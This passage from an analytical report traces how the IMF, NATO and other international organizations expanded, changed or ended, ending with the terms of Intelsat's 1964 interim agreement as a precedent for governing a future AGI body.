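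The Fund could also penalize members, and it had penalized other countries. In 1948 it barred France from borrowing after France adopted exchange rates that the Fund had rejected. In 1954 it required Czechoslovakia to leave after a dispute in which the government had changed its par value without consultation and withheld economic data. Barring the United States from borrowing would have had little effect, because it had little need of the Fund's loans. Expelling it would have deprived the Fund of its largest contributor and forced it to move its headquarters, because the Articles put the main office in the member country with the largest quota. Once every large member was floating its currency, no group of governments that had kept to the rule had enough votes to enforce it.

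The Fund's Managing Director, Pierre-Paul Schweitzer, suffered for his part in the 1971 negotiations. He had intervened in favour of devaluing the dollar against gold, which annoyed the US Treasury Secretary, John Connally. Truman reports that Connally let it be known in 1972 that the United States would not support Schweitzer for another term. Schweitzer left the next year.

The Fund advised members on how to float their currencies instead of punishing them for it. The IMF's *Annual Report 1974* (1974) announced guidelines for managing floating rates and presented them as a step towards an internationally agreed code. This was a sensible way to limit the damage, but it meant the Fund was regulating a practice its own charter prohibited.

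### The Second Amendment

From 1972 to 1974 a committee representing all the members tried to design a new system of par values. It failed mainly because the United States and France could not agree. The two governments reached a deal in late 1975, and ministers settled the remaining points in Jamaica in January 1976. The resulting amendment to the Fund's treaty needed acceptance by 77 of the 128 members, holding four-fifths of the votes, and came into force on 1 April 1978.

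Members may now choose any exchange arrangement except one that ties their currency to gold. *Article IV of the Fund's Articles of Agreement* (2006), a study by the IMF's Legal Department, calls this a "complete departure" from par values, which had been "the central feature of the Articles". The old Article IV required members to promote "exchange stability", while the new one requires them to promote "a stable system of exchange rates", in which the rates may move. The Fund can bring back par values with 85 per cent of the votes, but even then no member would have to adopt one.

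In return for this freedom, members accepted new duties that were much vaguer than the old rule. They must not manipulate exchange rates to gain an unfair advantage, and must "endeavor" to run their economies in a way that promotes orderly growth and reasonable price stability. A small group of governments had negotiated this text outside the Executive Board, and left the Board little room to change it when Directors and staff complained that it was ambiguous. *Strengthening the Soft International Law of Exchange Arrangements* cites the legal scholar Richard Edwards, who concluded that the American and French officials had never worked out examples of what would breach the duties on domestic policy.

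The members broke their charter first and amended it afterwards. They needed an amendment because the old rule was so exact. The World Bank's lawyers could reinterpret "political", and ESA's members could reinterpret "peaceful", but nobody could read a 1 per cent margin as permission to let currencies float. The rule's precision did not make members obey it, but it made the breach obvious and eventually meant that national governments and parliaments had to approve the change.

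In the members' defence, the rule had become very hard to keep, since it required central banks to buy or sell whatever amount speculators chose to move. Gold was less worried about floating itself than about the possibility that governments that had got away with one breach would lose interest in monetary law altogether. He thought the amendment had averted this danger by giving members duties they could meet.

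### From exchange rates to domestic policy

The amendment requires the Fund to exercise "firm surveillance" over members' exchange rate policies. In practice, the Fund's staff visit most countries every year, examine the budget, the banks and much else, and write a report for the Executive Board. The IMF's *Articles of Agreement* (2020) puts surveillance first among the Fund's key functions.

Lending also grew, although a country with a floating currency has no par value to defend. Oil prices nearly quadrupled after the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, and many importing countries could not pay. The Fund opened oil facilities in 1974 and 1975 and lent about $8 billion through them to 55 members, with few conditions. It had created a similar facility in 1963 for developing countries that lost income when commodity prices moved against them (IMF 2014).

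The debt crisis of the 1980s gave the Fund a larger role. Western banks had lent heavily to developing countries at floating interest rates, so the cost of these loans shot up when rates began to soar in 1979 (IMF 2017). Mexico ran out of money in August 1982. The Fund's Managing Director, Jacques de Larosière, told Mexico's bankers that he would not recommend a Fund loan of nearly $4 billion until they had promised $5 billion of their own. Besides lending to governments, the Fund was now organizing private lenders, a role the Articles do not expressly mention.

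The Fund's loan conditions also reached further into domestic policy. The founders had been wary of this, and the original Articles barred the Fund from opposing a necessary devaluation because of a member's "domestic social or political policies" and from publishing reports on changes to the "fundamental structure" of a member's economy. The *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* still requires the Fund's surveillance principles to respect domestic social and political policies, but a government that wants a loan has to accept the terms. The economist Morris Goldstein counted about 140 structural commitments in Indonesia's programme at its peak in 1998, including ending a monopoly on the clove trade. After much criticism, the Fund cut back such conditions in the 2000s.

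A more specific restriction also failed to constrain the Fund. The Articles forbid members to use the Fund's resources to meet "a large or sustained outflow of capital". In December 1997 the Fund nevertheless approved about $21 billion for South Korea, whose crisis consisted largely of foreign banks withdrawing their loans. The Articles set no figures for "large" or "sustained", so the Fund did not need an amendment to make this loan.

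In 2022 the Fund adopted a strategy on gender and opened a trust that makes long-term loans for climate and pandemic preparedness. The United States now calls this work mission creep. Trusts hold money separately from the Fund's main pool. Truman explains that the Fund uses them to get around a requirement to treat all members equally, for example to lend cheaply to poor countries. It created its first trust in 1976 under what Gold called an implied power, which the Second Amendment then wrote into the Articles. The amended Articles still tie the Fund's financial help to balance of payments problems, meaning trouble paying for imports and foreign debts. The Fund therefore justifies its climate loans by arguing that climate change threatens members' future balance of payments.

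### Why the Fund's work grew

The simplest explanation for why members kept the Fund after 1971 is that they found its money and staff useful. Oil importers needed credit in 1974, and in 1982 the United States wanted to protect American banks that had lent to Mexico. That explains less well the Fund's role in managing exchange rates among rich countries, which had largely excluded it from their own talks in the 1960s and again in 1971. After the late 1970s, hardly any rich country borrowed from the Fund until Iceland did in 2008. The members with the most votes could therefore approve tougher loan conditions without expecting to face them.

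The staff may also have sought new work for the Fund. De Larosière took the initiative in 1982, and staff drafted many of the later conditions. But they did not write the Fund's new mandate in the 1970s. The United States and France agreed on the central text, and the staff's objections changed little. Even some of the most intrusive conditions served the interests of particular members. For instance, South Korea's 1997 programme sped up the removal of the country's restrictions on Japanese goods.

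The breadth of Article I made all this easier. Its six purposes include promoting "international monetary cooperation" and lending to members so that they can correct payment problems without harming themselves or others. The oil loans fit the lending purpose comfortably. But this breadth does not explain how floating became lawful, because no purpose in Article I overrode the specific duty to maintain par values. The purposes outlasted that duty, and the amended text that FCDO (1978) published still lists "[t]o promote exchange stability" among them.

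If the founders had given the Fund only one purpose, "to maintain the par values of members' currencies", it would have had no lawful work after the par value system collapsed in 1973. Its members would have had to write a new mandate or close it. They might well have chosen a new mandate, given how much they wanted the loans. The Fund probably grew mainly because it was useful, and its broad purposes spared members from debating whether it should grow. The staff's ambitions seem to have affected the details of each programme more than the Fund's growth.

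### Quotas and the 85 per cent majority

The large members kept control of the Fund throughout. Votes depend mainly on quotas, and amendments and other big decisions, such as changing the quotas or selling gold, need an 85 per cent majority. The Second Amendment raised the threshold for amendments from 80 to 85 per cent, which preserved the American veto as the US share of votes slipped to about a fifth. That share is now about 16.5 per cent, still enough for a veto.

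The United States has considerable power over the Fund's size. In 2010 the members agreed to double the quotas, but the increase took effect only in January 2016, a month after the US Congress approved it.

The 85 per cent rule does much less to keep the Fund to its purposes, because the Fund needs only a majority of the votes cast to approve a loan or adopt a strategy on gender. A government with 16.5 per cent of the votes that wants the Fund to drop its climate work has to win over other members, or wait until the Fund needs a quota increase and bargain then.

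## NATO after 1991: an alliance that outlived its opponent

Twelve countries founded the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) in 1949 to protect themselves against the Soviet Union, which ceased to exist in December 1991. Since then NATO has fought in Bosnia, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Libya, and its membership has doubled. NATO's members took on these new tasks without amending their founding treaty, whereas the IMF's members had to amend theirs to make floating exchange rates lawful.

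### What the treaty limits

*The North Atlantic Treaty* (1949) has only fourteen articles and names no enemy. Under Article 5, members treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all, and each must help by taking whatever action it thinks necessary. Article 6 limits this to attacks on members' territory in Europe and North America, on Turkey, on members' islands in the North Atlantic north of the Tropic of Cancer, and on their forces in and around these places. Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982 gave Britain no claim to its allies' help under Article 5, because the islands are in the South Atlantic.

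Article 6 of the North Atlantic Treaty limits where an attack must happen to trigger the duty to help. It does not specify where the allies may fight together, and apart from a general promise to respect the UN Charter, the treaty forbids them very little. Under the principle of speciality, however, an international organisation may not do something merely because its treaty does not forbid it.

The North Atlantic Treaty has no end date, so the governments that wanted to keep NATO in 1991 did not have to do anything to renew it. After ten years any member could request a review, but this only obliges the members to consult each other (Article 12). After twenty years any member could leave on a year's notice, but the treaty would stay in force for the rest (Article 13). No member has ever left, although France withdrew its forces from the joint command in 1966.

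The North Atlantic Treaty has no amendment procedure. In 1951 the members signed a formal protocol to extend the defended area to Turkey. The original area also included French Algeria, and in January 1963, after Algerian independence, NATO's Council simply noted that the clauses about it no longer applied. After 1991 the members again relied on statements to make much larger changes.

### The Warsaw Pact's end date

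The Soviet Union and seven East European allies founded the Warsaw Pact in May 1955, days after West Germany joined NATO. Their treaty did have a fixed term. Article 11, in the text reproduced by the University of Maryland (1955), set it at twenty years, plus ten more for every member that did not give notice at least a year before the end. The treaty would also lapse if a general European treaty on collective security came into force.

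Its term therefore ran out in 1985. That April the members' leaders met in Warsaw and extended it for another twenty years. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Bloc Leaders Renew Warsaw Pact* reported that renewal was never in doubt, despite rumours that Hungary and Romania wanted a shorter term. A renewal date tests members' consent only if they can safely refuse, and these two countries had little freedom to insist on a shorter term. Soviet troops had crushed Hungary's uprising in 1956, after its government announced that it was leaving the Pact, and the Soviet Union had led an invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

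Most of the communist governments in Eastern Europe fell in 1989, and the Soviet Union was no longer willing to hold the Warsaw Pact together by force. *Termination of the Treaty*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, records that the remaining members signed a protocol in Prague on 1 July 1991 ending both the original treaty and its 1985 extension. The extended term had about fourteen years left. The treaty's end date made little difference in 1985 or 1991, because the Pact lasted as long as the Soviet Union was able and willing to impose it.

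### New tasks under an unchanged text

NATO's leaders adopted a new Strategic Concept in Rome in November 1991. A strategic concept is a policy document that describes the threats the members see and how they intend their forces to respond. All the governments must agree to it, but no parliament has to ratify it. In the 1991 Concept, the leaders stated that the alliance's scope and the members' rights and duties were unchanged.

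NATO's operations soon went further, and none of them responded to an attack on a member. From 1992 its ships monitored the UN embargo on Yugoslavia, and from April 1993 its aircraft enforced a UN ban on flights over Bosnia. In 1995 NATO bombed Bosnian Serb forces and then led a peacekeeping force of about 60,000. In March 1999, without Security Council authorization, it began bombing Yugoslavia over the treatment of Kosovo's Albanians.

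The leaders adopted the next Strategic Concept in Washington that April, while the bombing continued. It made operations like those in the Balkans a general task of the alliance, calling them "non-Article 5 crisis response operations", meaning military operations that do not depend on an attack on a member. The Concept also listed terrorism, organized crime and interruptions to the supply of vital resources among the risks to members' security. It omitted the earlier assurance about the alliance's scope, though it still described NATO's "purpose and nature" as unchanged.

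In practice this had the effect of a treaty amendment, since governments could now plan forces and missions on the basis that crisis response was part of NATO's role. Every government kept its veto, because NATO adopts its strategic concepts by consensus, just as a treaty without an amendment clause can normally change only if every party agrees. But the governments avoided ratification, which in the United States would have required a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

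Enlargement followed the treaty more closely. Article 10 lets the members invite any other European state by unanimous agreement, and every existing member has to ratify each accession. By 2004 NATO included every country that had been a Soviet ally in the Warsaw Pact in 1989, with East Germany included as part of a united Germany. Ratification gave national parliaments a formal say in who joined, but they had much less say over the alliance's purpose.

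### A tied court in 1994

German law gave opponents of this process an unusual opportunity to challenge it in court, because the constitution requires parliament to approve treaties that regulate the country's political relations. If NATO's members had in substance changed their treaty, the German government should have asked parliament first. The opposition Social Democrats took the government to the Federal Constitutional Court over German participation in the Adriatic and Bosnian operations and in a UN mission to Somalia. The Free Democrats, who were in the governing coalition, also sued, to get the law clarified.

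All eight judges agreed that Germany could send troops abroad as part of a system of mutual collective security. According to the headnotes in German History in Documents and Images' *Landmark Decision on Foreign Deployments of the Bundeswehr* (1994), a defensive alliance can qualify as such a system if it is strictly committed to keeping the peace.

The judges then split four to four on whether the government had bypassed parliament. Wiegandt (1995), in *Germany's International Integration*, explains that one group would require parliament's approval only for a real amendment. These judges thought NATO's declarations expressed only political intentions. They reasoned that when parliament approves a treaty with broad aims, it knows the members will adapt it to new situations. In their view, governments that say they are acting within an existing treaty do not mean to conclude a new one, and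 even if their practice went beyond the text, parliament could not force them to write an amendment.

The opposing opinion is printed with Nolte's *Bundeswehreinsätze in kollektiven Sicherheitssystemen* (1994), a commentary on the case. These four judges considered NATO a defensive alliance whose preamble was too vague to justify peacekeeping in other countries. They took Article 12 to show that the founders expected members to review and revise the treaty before widening its tasks. In their view, the government had put the treaty "on wheels". Each declaration and joint operation might be harmless alone, but together they could become a binding commitment, and nobody could say in advance which step would be decisive. The judges therefore thought the government should have asked parliament to approve the new tasks as soon as it began to act on them.

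A tie means that the Court finds no violation, so the government won on this point. But the Court also held that the Bundestag must approve each armed deployment, normally in advance, and it ruled against the government for not seeking that approval.

Nolte found neither opinion on the treaty convincing. The first group's test was clear but let governments decide whether parliament had a say. The other group's test had no clear boundary and could have slowed delicate negotiations. He also objected to the idea that members can pool their political will in whichever organization suits them. The members of the Food and Agriculture Organization, for example, could not simply decide to have it monitor air traffic, and a flight ban by the Security Council would not by itself give the organization that power. He thought NATO's treaty could be read, using implied powers, as allowing the alliance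 to support the UN. But he wanted the judges to decide that question, and both groups had avoided a clear answer. His complaint is fair, because whether the new tasks fit the treaty mattered to all the members, not only to Germany's parliament.

### The 1999 Concept in court

The Party of Democratic Socialism (PDS), the successor to East Germany's ruling party, challenged the government's approval of the 1999 Strategic Concept. The Federal Constitutional Court (2001) rejected the challenge on 22 November 2001. It first found that the members had not intended to amend the treaty, because the Concept had no ratification clause and consisted mostly of analysis and general declarations.

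The judges then asked whether its content amended the treaty anyway, which would have required a sufficiently clear inconsistency with the existing text. The Court conceded that crisis response was an important expansion of NATO's tasks that the treaty had not implied, and it noted that the assurance of 1991 had disappeared. But it still classed the change as a "further development" of a treaty with open wording. Collective defence remained in place, and members would decide on each crisis operation case by case, with no duty to take part.

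If an important and unforeseen new task can count as developing a treaty rather than amending it, the distinction between the two is thin, and governments can avoid a vote in parliament by choosing their words carefully. The Court accepted that a treaty's content could change gradually in this way, but thought the government needed room to conduct foreign policy and that parliament had other means of control. The Bundestag could question ministers, pass resolutions and refuse funding, and it had to approve new NATO members and every deployment of troops.

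The vote on deployments is the strongest of these controls, but a government can put heavy pressure on its own members of parliament. Wiegandt had pointed out that rejecting a mission the government wanted would usually amount to a vote of no confidence. Less than a week before the 2001 ruling, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder had openly tied a vote on troops for the campaign against terrorism to a vote of confidence in himself. *Quo Vadis Democratic Control*, an article in the *German Law Journal*, argued that this denied parliament and the public a serious debate. In *Die NATO und das Verfassungsrecht*, Sauer (2002) regretted that the Court had passed up the chance to strengthen parliament's role.

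The Court held that the government acts ultra vires if it helps to develop NATO beyond the programme that parliament approved. The change must contradict "essential structural decisions" of the treaty, so a breach of individual articles is not enough. NATO must also continue to serve peace, and the constitution would not allow Germany to belong to an alliance that prepared wars of aggression. The judges saw no sign of such a transformation, partly because the Concept promised that operations would comply with international law. They thus relied heavily on the wording of a document that the members had adopted during a bombing campaign of disputed legality.

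NATO's mission in Afghanistan tested the limit. The alliance took over the international security force there in August 2003 and was responsible for the whole country by October 2006. When Germany sent reconnaissance aircraft in 2007, the parliamentary group of the PDS and its allies argued that NATO had turned itself into a global security provider. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 July 2007* (2007) confirmed that NATO's operations must have a connection to the security of the Euro-Atlantic area. The court found that the Afghan mission had this connection because a stable Afghanistan would be less likely to shelter terrorists who might attack NATO members, as al-Qaeda had done on 11 September 2001. The judges added that they would not replace the governments' security assessments with their own.

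Many distant conflicts could pass this test, much as the World Bank can cite economic effects of most political events. The Court also declined to review NATO's original decisions to lead the Afghan mission and then expand it, because the applicants had missed a six-month deadline. Such a deadline makes sense for a single decision but works badly against a change made in many small steps over fifteen years, which was the danger that half the judges had identified in 1994.

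### Why the members kept NATO

The political scientist Celeste Wallander argued that NATO survived because its assets could be reused. *The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre 2022) summarizes her argument that the members had invested in a command structure and ways of working together that remained valuable for other purposes after the Cold War. For example, the members had bought AWACS radar aircraft to warn of a Soviet attack, but could also use them to supervise the flight ban over Bosnia. Germany supplied more than 30 per cent of the military personnel in the integrated crews, which was one reason Germany's Constitutional Court refused in April 1993 to order their withdrawal while the main case was pending.

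NATO's members turned to it in Bosnia instead of creating something new partly because they could reuse its equipment and staff. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the Warsaw Pact also had a joint command and its members discarded it. Reusing existing assets saves money only for governments that still want to cooperate.

Another explanation is that people with a stake in NATO looked for new work to justify it. In 1993 the American senator Richard Lugar said that NATO had to go "out of area or out of business". Dijkstra and Debre describe how this became a mantra and how the United States pursued it with NATO officials. The officials had an interest in NATO's survival, but they could not send aircraft without the agreement of every member government. They probably had more influence over the proposals than over whether NATO would continue.

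The threat from Moscow may only have receded after 1991, in which case NATO never lost its original purpose. Many of the new members in Eastern Europe joined mainly for protection against Russia. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, after which Finland and Sweden gave up their long-standing policies of staying out of alliances. This account benefits from hindsight. Most members had cut their armed forces deeply, and as late as 2010 NATO's Strategic Concept called the threat of a conventional attack low. Critics such as the political scientist John Mearsheimer argue that enlargement provoked Russia, in which case NATO's survival helped revive the threat. Defenders of enlargement reply that the countries Russia invaded, Georgia and Ukraine, were both outside the alliance.

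NATO entered 2026 with 32 members. In 2025 they had promised to raise defence and related spending to 5 per cent of GDP by 2035. The alliance's main task is once again to deter Russia. The American commitment has become less certain, and President Trump has pressed Denmark, another founding member, to give up Greenland.

The treaty had no end date, so the members never had to agree on a reason for keeping it. A fifty-year term would have expired in August 1999, shortly after the Kosovo war. The members would very probably have renewed the treaty, but some of their parliaments would have had to vote on whether to continue the alliance in its changed form.

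## How international organizations end

More than a third of the international organizations founded since 1815 have ended, despite a common belief that such organizations almost never close. NATO's long life fits that belief, and large organizations seldom end. Very few organizations have closed because they reached an end date in their founding treaty.

### Five routes

In *Death of international organizations* (2018), the political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni draws on legal scholarship to distinguish five ways an organization can end.

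- Expiry: the term in the founding treaty runs out and the members do not extend it. The European Coal and Steel Community ended this way in 2002.
- Dissolution: the members agree to close the organization, as the members of the Warsaw Pact did in 1991.
- Succession: the members replace the organization with a new one that takes over some or all of its work, but has a substantially different mandate or membership. The World Trade Organization replaced the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1995.
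- Merger or absorption: two organizations combine, or one becomes part of another. The International Bureau of Education joined UNESCO in 1969.
- Desuetude: the members stop using the organization without formally closing it. Germany left the international commissions for the rivers Elbe and Oder in November 1936. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), in *What kills international organisations?*, nobody ever dissolved the two commissions, but they never met again.

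Desuetude is the hardest of these endings to put a date on. Researchers usually treat an organization as dead after ten years without a full meeting or other activity, but they can still disagree about whether a meeting took place. Dijkstra and Debre list the Arab Maghreb Union, a North African body, as dead because, by their account, its plenary has not met since 2007. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, reports that the Union met in full in 2012, for the first time in eighteen years.

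### How many have ended

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni traced 561 organizations that states founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states and a permanent secretariat or headquarters, and she left out bodies that other organizations had created. By 2015, 218 of them (39 per cent) had ended.

| Route | Organizations |
|---|---|
| Succession | 61 |
| Dissolution | 58 |
| Desuetude | 48 |
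| Merger or absorption | 40 |
| Expiry | 4 |

How the few others ended is unknown. The organizations that ended had lasted 23 years on average, and about half closed within twenty years of their founding. The average leaves out the 343 organizations that were still running, so it is not a life expectancy for organizations in general. Of the 24 organizations founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015.

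Many of the closures came in periods of upheaval. At least a quarter of the existing organizations ended in the 1930s, and at least a quarter of those existing in the 1940s ended in that decade. The rate was 5 per cent in the 1980s, but rose to 18 per cent in the 1990s, after the Cold War. Security organizations were especially likely to end without a successor. Technical ones lasted longer, and when they ended, a new body often continued their work.

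Eilstrup-Sangiovanni also concludes that organizations with broad functions survive better than those with a narrow purpose, because they can shift to other activities. If so, a restricted mandate would tend to shorten an organization's life. Her statistics only weakly support her conclusion. General-purpose organizations ended less often than economic ones, but organizations that covered a wide range of issues survived no better than those with a medium or narrow range.

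Dijkstra and Debre count fewer endings, 140 of 534 organizations (26 per cent), mainly because they exclude organizations that were replaced or absorbed by another. Including those cases brings the total in the dataset they used to 200 (37 per cent), close to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's figure. The remaining differences come from judgments about particular cases. In *Governance abhors a vacuum*, Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild (2023) found that the datasets differ in about a fifth of cases on whether an organization had a successor. One lists the League of Nations as replaced by the UN, and another lists it as dead.

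### Large organizations and "zombies"

Major international organizations have died less often than minor ones. Dijkstra and Debre call an organization major if it has at least half of the world's states as members, at least fifty staff, or strong institutions such as a court. In the dataset, 10 per cent of the 153 major organizations had died, compared with 33 per cent of the 381 minor ones. None of the eleven organizations that met all three conditions had died.

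The result for the eleven is weaker than it looks, because the League of Nations, which had 57 members and 158 staff, could not be counted among them. The dataset has no rating for the strength of the League's institutions. When Dijkstra and Debre checked the records by hand, the number of major organizations that had ended rose from 16 to 21, about 14 per cent of all major organizations in the study. Even so, major organizations were clearly less likely to end than minor ones.

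Many surviving organizations achieve little. Gray studied seventy economic organizations between 1948 and 2013 and classed about 52 per cent as alive, 10 per cent as dead and 38 per cent as "zombies", which continue to operate without making progress towards their goals. She counted an active organization as a zombie if its members traded less with one another than she estimated they normally would, given the size of their economies, the distances between them and ties such as a common language.

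This is a crude test of whether an organization is useful. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) did little to free trade, but since 1990 it has built what many consider Africa's most effective peacekeeping system, as Gray notes. Still, her results suggest that governments often leave an unproductive organization running instead of closing it.

### Why organizations survive

Scholars explain the survival of international organizations in several ways. Realists, who see organizations as tools of powerful states, expect them to last roughly as long as those states want them. Institutionalists argue that members may keep a mediocre organization because negotiating a new one would take effort and could fail, or because they can put its assets to new uses, as NATO's members did in Bosnia. Constructivists think governments come to take an organization's rules for granted. Other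 scholars point to the staff, who have jobs and pensions to protect and may look for new tasks when the old ones run out.

The staff explanation has some statistical support. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, analysed 150 organizations and found that only secretariat size helped to explain which ones died without a successor. Those with more than fifty staff were less likely to die. Wars between members and falling national incomes had no significant effect. But governments tend to pay for large secretariats in organizations they value, so the staff may not be the reason these organizations survive. Debre and Dijkstra do not claim to settle this.

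The 61 successions show that states are often willing to start again with a new organization, which counts against the idea that organizations survive because replacing them is difficult and expensive. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni suggests that one possible reason is that a new treaty lets members get around a government that is blocking reform of the old organization. A charter that is very hard to amend may therefore lead dissatisfied members to replace the organization.

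### Withdrawals, including the American ones of 2026

An organization can usually survive the loss of a member, even a powerful one. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, examined withdrawals up to 2014 and found that the organization later died in about 16 per cent of cases. A single state's departure did not measurably change the risk. When a third of the members left, the risk was about three times as high as when none or very few did. Only two of the organizations that lost a leading regional power, such as the United States, Germany or Brazil, later died. In 40 per cent of all withdrawals, the departing state eventually returned.

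A White House memorandum of 7 January 2026 ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them within the UN system. Its withdrawal from WHO took effect later that month, and it is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. In the two centuries that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied, they found only 39 instances of an organization losing a leading regional power in a given year. Their results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when the largest contributor leaves dozens of bodies at once.

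WHO's members have so far adapted to the American departure. In May 2025, while it was still pending, they cut the planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by about a fifth and agreed to raise their own membership dues by 20 per cent. ECOWAS has also continued since losing a fifth of its members in January 2025, when Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger left. Both cases are recent, and organizations often decline for years before they close.

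### The missing figure on end dates

Only organizations with an end date can expire, and most have none, so four expiries out of 218 endings do not prove that end dates fail. The international lawyer Jan Klabbers notes in *Dissolution and succession* (2012) that states usually create organizations without any definite period in mind. Four expiries would mean that 40 per cent of fixed-term organizations ended on schedule if only 10 of the 561 organizations had fixed terms, but 4 per cent if 100 did.

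The count also leaves out organizations that had an end date but closed in some other way. The Inter-Allied Rhineland High Commission, which oversaw the occupation of western Germany after the First World War, had an expiry date, but Dijkstra and colleagues observe that its end was decided before that date.

None of these studies reports what share of fixed-term organizations closed on time, which we would need to know to judge whether end dates work. Debre and Dijkstra came closest, because they read founding treaties for clauses that make change easier. They found that such clauses had no effect on survival, but they recorded sunset clauses and amendment procedures as a single item. A treaty with an amendment procedure and no end date is therefore coded the same way as one that expires after ten years. Until researchers list every founding treaty with an end date and check whether the members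 extended it, the best evidence comes from individual cases.

### Who gets the assets

When an organization closes, its members have to decide what to do with its property, staff and unfinished work. Dijkstra and colleagues followed 26 major organizations after they ended. Other institutions fully replaced nine of them and took over some of the functions or assets of another twelve. Only five disappeared without passing anything substantial to another body.

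Successor organizations often took the assets and refused the liabilities. The European Union took over the satellite centre and research institute of the Western European Union, a defence alliance that closed in 2011, but not the alliance's staff. UNESCO accepted the archives of the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics but refused its employees, who would have been expensive. Dissolution therefore seldom destroys what an organization has built. If the founders have not decided who will receive the valuable parts, the members must bargain over them at the end, when they may no longer be on good terms.

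### The League of Nations, 1946

The League of Nations dissolved itself at its last Assembly in April 1946. The League had failed to stop Japanese, Italian and German aggression in the 1930s, and the UN had already existed for about six months. In principle, the victors of the Second World War could have reformed the League instead of creating the UN, but the two strongest had reasons not to. The United States had never joined the League, and the Soviet Union resented its expulsion in 1939 for invading Finland. The League's officials could do little to save it. The war had scattered them between Geneva, London and North America, and those who attended the UN's founding conference in San Francisco at first had no assigned seats.

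The UN took over the League's buildings, furniture, library, archives and some of its money. About 200 League officials went on to work for the UN, and the League's Geneva headquarters, the Palais des Nations, is still the UN's main European office. These assets were easy to reuse because they were not specific to the League. A 1939 League report also provided the blueprint for the UN's Economic and Social Council.

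The League's supervision of the mandates, former German and Ottoman territories that other states governed on its behalf, did not pass to the UN so smoothly. The last Assembly noted that those states intended to respect their mandates until they agreed on new arrangements with the UN, but it did not expressly transfer the League's supervisory role. South Africa, which governed Namibia under a mandate, refused to place the territory under the UN's trusteeship system and argued that its duty to report on Namibia had ended with the League.

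### The International Refugee Organization, 1952

States set up the International Refugee Organization (IRO) in 1946 as a temporary body to look after and resettle people the war had displaced in Europe. It helped about 1.5 million of them. It had nearly 2,900 international staff in 1949 and spent around $400 million in total. Its members first planned to close it in mid-1950, but they extended its work several times and closed it in early 1952.

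The United States paid more than half the costs of the International Refugee Organization (IRO) and wanted it to end. The number of refugees in Western Europe was also falling, and the IRO's camps there had little value for anything else. The staff shrank to 1,684 by the end of 1950 and 677 a year later. Dijkstra and Debre found no drive among the employees to keep the organization alive, so the IRO is an exception to the idea that a large secretariat will fight for its survival.

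Responsibility for the remaining refugees passed mainly to the countries where they lived, such as Germany, Austria and Italy. A new intergovernmental committee outside the UN, the forerunner of the International Organization for Migration, took over much of the work of moving migrants overseas. The UN also created the Office of the High Commissioner for Refugees (UNHCR). Its budget was $300,000, compared with more than $150 million for the IRO, and it received no UN money for operations.

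Eilstrup-Sangiovanni gives the IRO as an example of succession, so it is probably not among her four expiries, even though it was meant to be temporary and did close. The UN General Assembly also set up its successor, UNHCR, as a temporary body, with a three-year term from January 1951. The Assembly then renewed the mandate, usually for five years at a time, until December 2003, when it removed the time limit and allowed UNHCR to continue until the refugee problem is solved.

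## Intelsat and the European Coal and Steel Community: two bodies founded for a limited term

Intelsat and the European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC) were both founded for a limited term, and their members broadly kept to it. Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network, started in 1964 under an interim agreement. Its members replaced the agreement in 1973, about three years later than planned. The ECSC regulated the coal and steel industries of six European countries, and later of fifteen. Its fifty-year treaty expired on schedule in July 2002.

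### The interim bargain of 1964

In the early 1960s the United States led in communications satellites and could have built a global system alone. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States wanted partners because the Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first man into space, and a network open to developing countries promised a quick American success. American officials also feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a private monopoly that served only rich countries. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company with some directors appointed by the president, to set up a global system with other nations.

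European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. They negotiated as a bloc instead. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans accepted interim terms that favoured the United States in return for a commitment to negotiate new ones later. The American negotiators had expected to make this concession and tried to make the interim period as long as possible.

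Votes depended on each member's expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1 per cent. Countries that joined later could hold no more than 17 per cent between them, and the founders' shares shrank in proportion to make room, so the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. (These figures do not quite fit together, since 83 per cent of 60.1 is only 49.9. The initial share was probably closer to 61 per cent.)

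The United States therefore had a permanent majority, but for fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, it also needed the support of members with another 12.5 per cent of the votes. If the members had not agreed within sixty days, some of these decisions needed only another 8.5 per cent, exactly the share that Canada, Australia and Japan held together. The Europeans could delay such a decision but could not block it if those three sided with the United States. COMSAT also managed the whole system.

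### What would have happened if the talks had failed

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) set a timetable for moving to permanent arrangements. Under Article IX, Intelsat's governing committee had to submit a report by 1 January 1969 recommending permanent arrangements, and the United States had to convene a conference within three months of the report. The parties then had to "seek to ensure" that the new arrangements would begin as soon as practicable, with 1 January 1970 as the target. They had to meet and try, but could miss the target without breaching the agreement.

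Under Article XV, the interim agreement would remain in force until the definitive arrangements replaced it. If the talks had failed, the United States would have kept its majority and COMSAT would have continued to manage the system for as long as the deadlock lasted. Article IX even required the committee to consider making the interim arrangements permanent. An unhappy member could leave on three months' notice, but it still had to pay its share of existing contracts and would have had no satellites of its own. Article XV avoided a legal dispute about what would happen after the target date, but it rewarded the strongest member for delay. The Forethought draft for a joint AGI body has no equivalent provision.

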